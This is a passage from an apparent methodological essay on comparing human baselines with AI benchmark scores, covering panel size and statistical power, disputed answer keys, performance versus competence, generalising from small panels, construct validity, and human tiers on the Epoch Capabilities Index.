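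The difference in repeated actions is based on more data, with 150 pairs of playthroughs for people and 918 for models. However, the models were all versions of Claude Opus 5 using six research methods for remembering experience, and their peaks were between 51 and 66. One of the six methods keeps nothing from earlier playthroughs, so a model using it can't detect that it is repeating actions from them. The comparison left out the stronger set-ups, which used OpenCode and Claude Code.

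Results in individual games fit the idea better. The best students beat Claude Opus 5.5 in *GemForge*, which rewards trying new combinations of ingredients. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 decided after a single failed combination that a whole class of them was useless, and it kept repeating a plan it knew. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead in *RedEye*, which requires a long sequence of correct steps, and in *Model Auditor*. In *Model Auditor*, the two students with the highest peaks ran 40 and 17 tests in their first playthrough and none in their last. They may have lost patience or thought they already understood the machine.

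### Making a small panel more informative

The easiest improvement is to publish every participant's score. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei et al. reviewed 113 human baselines, concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models robustly, and offered a reporting checklist. For SimpleBench, listing the nine participants' scores on the leaderboard would replace the assumed spread of 8 points with a measured one.

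With individual scores, readers can also compare people and models on the same number of tries. Suppose five people score 60%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model's score is the better of two runs. The best human score of 60% is too strict a standard because it comes from five tries. Of the ten possible pairs of people, the better score is 60% in four, 30% in five and 20% in one. The average, 41%, is a fairer comparison for the model's better run. Li and colleagues could likewise compare the average best score from random groups of three students with the best of a model's three trials.

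People and models should also answer the same questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and success rates vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points for both people and models. If each group gets its own 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of 4.2 points. If both groups answer the same questions and their success rates on them have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, because an unusually hard question lowers both scores.

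Finally, researchers can work out before the study how many people they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $d$ points with a 95% interval, the panel needs about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

people, plus about two more if the panel is small. This treats the model's score as exact.

| True gap | People needed if $s$ is 8 | People needed if $s$ is 12 |
|---|---|---|
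| 1.8 points | 155 | 349 |
| 2.9 | 60 | 135 |
| 5 | 21 | 46 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 |

SimpleBench would have needed about 155 people, not nine, to confirm a lead of 1.8 points. Longer tests would reduce that number, because much of the assumed spread comes from giving each person only 25 questions. If everyone answered all 213, the standard deviation would fall from 8 to about 4 points, and 39 people would be enough. But they would give about 8,300 answers in total, compared with 3,900 from 155 people who answer 25 each, so the larger panel is the better choice unless participants are very hard to find.

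## From a gap in scores to a gap in ability

When people do better than a model on a benchmark, the usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People scored higher than the model.
2. Both took the test under the same conditions.
3. So people have an ability that the model lacks.

When a model scores above the human baseline under the same conditions, people often conclude that it has the ability being tested, and more of it than humans do.

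Both arguments also hold only if the ability in question caused the difference in scores. Someone can score well without the ability or badly despite having it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails because of nerves.

### When people disagree with the answer key

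Even a gap in scores can mislead if the answer key is doubtful. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, social situations and moral judgement, and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people on Prolific. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions but 45% for judging whether a statement is supportive, where guessing would give 50%.

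One of the statements was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label is "unsupportive", but participants rated the statement 69.4 on average, on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. A model that answers "unsupportive" therefore gets a point that most people miss. A model that scored 90% on such a benchmark would be 20 points above the human average, but that would mostly show that it predicts the benchmark makers' opinions well.

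Participants rated each answer option with a slider instead of picking one, and some may have been careless, so the true disagreement may be smaller. But careless ratings would average around 50, not 69.4.

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like systems, which also make similar mistakes and are unsure about the same things. A calculator is human-level at arithmetic without being human-like. Their advice to use people's actual responses as the standard is meant for tests of human-likeness, and it makes less sense for mathematics, where the answer most people give can still be wrong.

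### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers comparing people with machines should distinguish performance on a test from underlying competence, as psychologists do when they study infants and animals.

In experiments, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float in the air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect objects to fall, and drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well. Removing an obstacle like poor hand control doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, though. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak.

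Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- **Give the machine a human limit.** Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a program call it a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made programs look through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called the cat a dog.
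- **Give people a machine's limit.** Some programs label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each side.** People recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but they had been tested on pieces chosen for people. With pieces chosen for programs, their accuracy collapsed too.

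The last method does not give people and programs literally the same conditions, because they see different pictures. Inferring a gap in ability requires conditions that hinder both sides about equally. Identical conditions often do this, but not when one side finds them much harder, as people do when a coloured grid is presented as 900 numbers.

Some differences between people and models remained. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. These networks are much older than today's models, so the result is weak evidence about current AI.

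### Nested sentences

A dispute about grammar shows how unequal preparation can produce a gap in scores. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys". A reader has to remember "keys" while matching "man" with "holds".

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 on such sentences by checking whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Without "near the cabinet", the models almost always chose the right form of the inner verb. With those three words, they did worse than chance when the inner noun was singular and the other two were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". This suggests that the plural nouns made the models favour "hold",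 since random guessing would be right half the time.

The "unlike humans" in the title relied on an earlier experiment with 61 Italian psychology students, described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The students read 540 sentences over two sessions and had to spot the faulty ones. They received instructions, 40 practice trials at the start of each session, and feedback on their answer after every sentence, whereas GPT-2 got no examples or feedback.

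In a 2023 re-analysis, Lampinen gave a larger model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test sentence. He also looked at how the students had done when they first encountered the difficult sentences. Millière (2024) describes the re-analysis in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

| | Preparation | Result on the difficult sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | Below chance in one condition |
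| Students, first few encounters | Instructions and practice trials | Near chance |
| Students, whole experiment | The same, plus feedback after each sentence | Above chance |
| Chinchilla | Several example sentences | Better than the students |

Chinchilla also did as well as people or better on sentences with deeper nesting than the students had seen.

The examples are probably part of the reason Chinchilla succeeded. Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, but so is GPT-3, which Millière notes failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples. The examples may have given Chinchilla a new ability rather than revealed one it already had, but the same is true of the students' practice and feedback.

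The students also read in Italian, seeing one word every half second, while GPT-2 was tested in English. The human error rate counts only violations that students missed. At least a third of the sentences were faulty, and up to two thirds if every filler sentence contained a mistake, so a student who often pressed "incorrect" when unsure would have missed few violations. The original gap in scores was real, but it couldn't show that language models in general lack the human ability to handle nested sentences.

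Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same instructions, including any worked examples. Here that would have meant either showing GPT-2 some examples or counting only the students' first few answers.

### Extra demands that hide an ability

A test can require skills it isn't meant to measure. A word problem about apples tests reading as well as arithmetic. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra requirements task demands. Larger numbers aren't a task demand in this sense, because they make the arithmetic itself harder.

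They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each model faced a more demanding and a less demanding version of four tasks:

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing patterns in grids of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of two given answers |
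| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability directly |
| Recognising correct grammar | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer.

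Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship was statistically significant for three of the four abilities but not for resisting tempting answers. One model, OLMo 7B, also showed its ability earlier in training when the test was less demanding.

Guessing may explain part of the result for the first two abilities. A model that lacks the ability will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it, so it has a large gap without any hidden ability. A perfect model has no gap. Guessing doesn't create a gap on the grammar test, because it is right half the time in both versions. The grammar test is therefore better evidence that demanding tests underestimate small models' abilities, although the relationship with size was only just significant there.

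Reading off probabilities is a good way to find out what a model knows, but it makes comparison with people harder, because nobody can read the probability of a sentence from a person's brain. Millière reports that critics object to this method for that reason, and also because they think a sentence is either grammatical or not, rather than more or less likely. He replies that comparing two nearly identical sentences still shows whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical rule. Both sides have a point. The method can show that a model has the knowledge, but a score from it shouldn't appear beside the score of people who had to answer a question.

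### Obstacles and excuses

Researchers often warn that a model may have used a trick to get a good score, but they less often ask whether something other than a lack of ability caused a bad one. Millière and Rathkopf consider this an anthropocentric bias, one form of which is to assume that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability. Besides task demands, they mention two possible causes of failure. A model may not get enough computation to reason before it answers, or one of its internal processes may interfere with another, as when memorised answers get in the way of a general method it has also learned.

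The other form is to dismiss an ability because the model exercises it differently from people. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add. Testing it on new sums will show whether it can add or has only memorised a long list of sums.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for research but not as a list of requirements. Their position responds to the objection that a model should be judged by how people think in language, since people are the only undisputed example of it.

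It isn't always clear which demands are extra. In one kind of letter puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Models solved such puzzles well but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models did badly without a program to help them. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the screen.

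A researcher can always blame a model's failure on another obstacle, so a good explanation has to make a prediction. If counting is the problem, numbering the letters for people and models should close most of the gap. If it doesn't, the case for a missing ability is stronger, as it was with Nim. Likewise, a researcher who blames a panel's low score on boredom should be able to raise the score with shorter sessions or better pay.

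A comparison can also be unfair because the human standard is too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. Readers would make this mistake if they took the pooled human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for the score of an ordinary person.

### Does competence matter in practice?

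A company choosing a model for bookkeeping today needs to know how well it performs under realistic conditions, and may not care why it makes mistakes. If the model gets 10% of the invoices wrong in the company's software, the company has to correct them even if the model could have done better with another prompt.

Most benchmarks do not test under realistic conditions. An employee can ask a colleague what an unclear invoice means, and a company can write better instructions after seeing the first mistakes. A test that forbids both does not become more realistic by forbidding them for people and models alike.

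Competence matters more for decisions about the future. If a model fails because it lacks an ability, the company may have to wait for a better model, but a software update may be enough if the failure occurs because the harness discards the model's earlier reasoning. Competence also matters in tests for dangerous abilities, because someone with a better prompt or better tools may get the model to do what it failed to do in the test.

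### From this panel to people in general

Suppose a comparison is fair and the people in the panel really are better at the task than the model. Whether people in general are also better depends on how the panel differs from everyone else.

If researchers know how the panel differs, they can reweight the results. Suppose that eight graduates average 70% on a test and two people without a degree average 50%. The panel's average is 66%. In a country where 30% of adults have a degree, the adjusted average is

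$$0.3\times 70\%+0.7\times 50\%=56\% .$$

This adjustment relies heavily on two people, who may be unusual among people without a degree if they are friends of the researchers. A representative sample would provide much better evidence.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to go further and estimate how the whole world's population would do. They start with results from existing tests, including the PISA and TIMSS school studies. For each question, they tell a language model who took the test and what share of them got it right, and ask it to estimate the share for the world population. They then convert this share, $p$, into a difficulty level:

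$$L=-\log_B p .$$

If $B$ is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer has level 1 and one that 1% can answer has level 2. A suitable $B$ is estimated for each ability.

Romero and colleagues checked the method by having the language model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and they report low errors for the best versions. This is encouraging, but predicting how all the participants in a school study did is easier than predicting how a 70-year-old who left school at 12 would do, and no results exist to check the second kind of prediction. Using a language model's predictions about people as the standard for judging language models is also awkward. Testing a few hundred people from groups the original studies left out would show whether the estimates can be trusted.

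### From first-time players to practised ones

A model that beats novices may still be far behind people who have practised. The reverse can also happen, as with the students who at first scored near chance on difficult sentences.

Comparing novices with regular players isn't enough to measure the effect of practice. Regular players did far better than novices in the Connections study, but people who are bad at word games are less likely to become regular players. It is better to follow the same people over time, giving them new puzzles in each session, until their scores stop rising.

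Even then, the result applies only to the amount of practice that the people tested had. Ten playthroughs of a board game can show what a person learns in a few weeks of evenings, but not what they could achieve after five years, so researchers who want to make a claim about experts have to test them.

### From one task to a wider ability

A high score on a board game might show a talent for planning, a good memory for rules, or just skill at that game. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

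A model can score well without having the ability its score suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn on ordinary rides almost perfectly without having a coherent map of the streets. When researchers added valid but unlikely detours, its performance collapsed, and the map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets.

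A test of the wider ability therefore needs tasks that look different but require the same skill. If a model learns unfamiliar board games, card games and computer programs about as quickly as people do, it becomes plausible that it learns as well as people. EBR-bench alone can't show this, particularly since one powerful card that Epoch later banned could produce a perfect score.

Researchers can also infer general capabilities from tasks whose scores rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does this with the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. But scores on two tasks may be correlated among models because the same training improves both, even if they are uncorrelated among people. To compare people and models on a common ability, researchers need to find similar correlations in both groups.

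Another approach is to measure how long tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. It cites a study in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of how long a model can work at any job.

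### Human tiers on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts people on a closely related scale by treating each group as another model. The paper's claims about average people and experts require all three steps at once, because they are based on particular panels and tests.

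The lab collected published human baselines and sorted them into tiers. Average people are mostly crowd workers. Skilled generalists have an advanced education outside the relevant field, and domain experts have a PhD in it or are working towards one. Top performers include medal winners, and a committee combines the results of several people.

| Tier | Score on the scale | Human results behind it | When leading models reached it |
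|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | No date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH level 5 90% | October 2027 (forecast) |

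The scale is based on very few human results, and they measure different things. On MATH level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the 40% comes from one computer science PhD student and the 90% from one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, is an estimate by MMLU's makers. The 79.6% on PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with each other. On FrontierMath, the 35% is a pooled score for about 40 people who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access.

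The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. The score shows that the questions were too hard for them. But a much less able group, such as ten-year-olds, might have scored about the same, so a result like this can't place a group precisely on a scale of ability.

The lab also removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and SimpleBench, because people find them easy and models have found them hard. With all the benchmarks included, average people came out above both skilled generalists and domain experts. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a group with ability $C$ gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty $D$:

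$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-D)}} .$$

Models score poorly on a puzzle benchmark, so it gets a high difficulty of 3. Average people score 90% on it, which gives them an ability of 5.2. Experts take only a science test with a difficulty of 1.5 and score 70%, which gives them an ability of 2.3. The experts would probably have done at least as well as average people on the puzzles.

Removing the puzzles puts the tiers in a sensible order, but it also removes the tasks on which ordinary people have the greatest advantage over models. The lab says its main results apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks. The evidence is that models passed a line based on how crowd workers did on two sets of exam-style questions, so "Models passed the average human in December 2022" is much too broad. A commenter on the lab's article objected that average people are still employable, and the lab agreed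 that reaching a tier doesn't mean a model can replace the people in it.

The forecast for top performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but the interval leaves out uncertainty about where the top-performer line should be. Because that line is based on only two results, this uncertainty could easily be larger than the interval's ten-month width.

In a later version, the lab replaced the single scale with four, for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, longer practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This makes more sense, since someone can be good at puzzles and know little chemistry. But only 6% of the possible combinations of benchmark and test-taker had a result. To try to get a stable answer, the lab assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, so the order of those tiers is partly an assumption. Even then, the results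 varied when the lab ran the calculation ten times. The best models were above average people in abstract reasoning in six runs and below them in four.

More results from the same kinds of panel wouldn't solve this problem. The lab wants average people to take hard benchmarks and experts to take easy ones, so that each group has results across the whole range. If the same 30 crowd workers and 30 scientists answered both the puzzles and the science questions, their answers would determine how the two groups rank on each scale.
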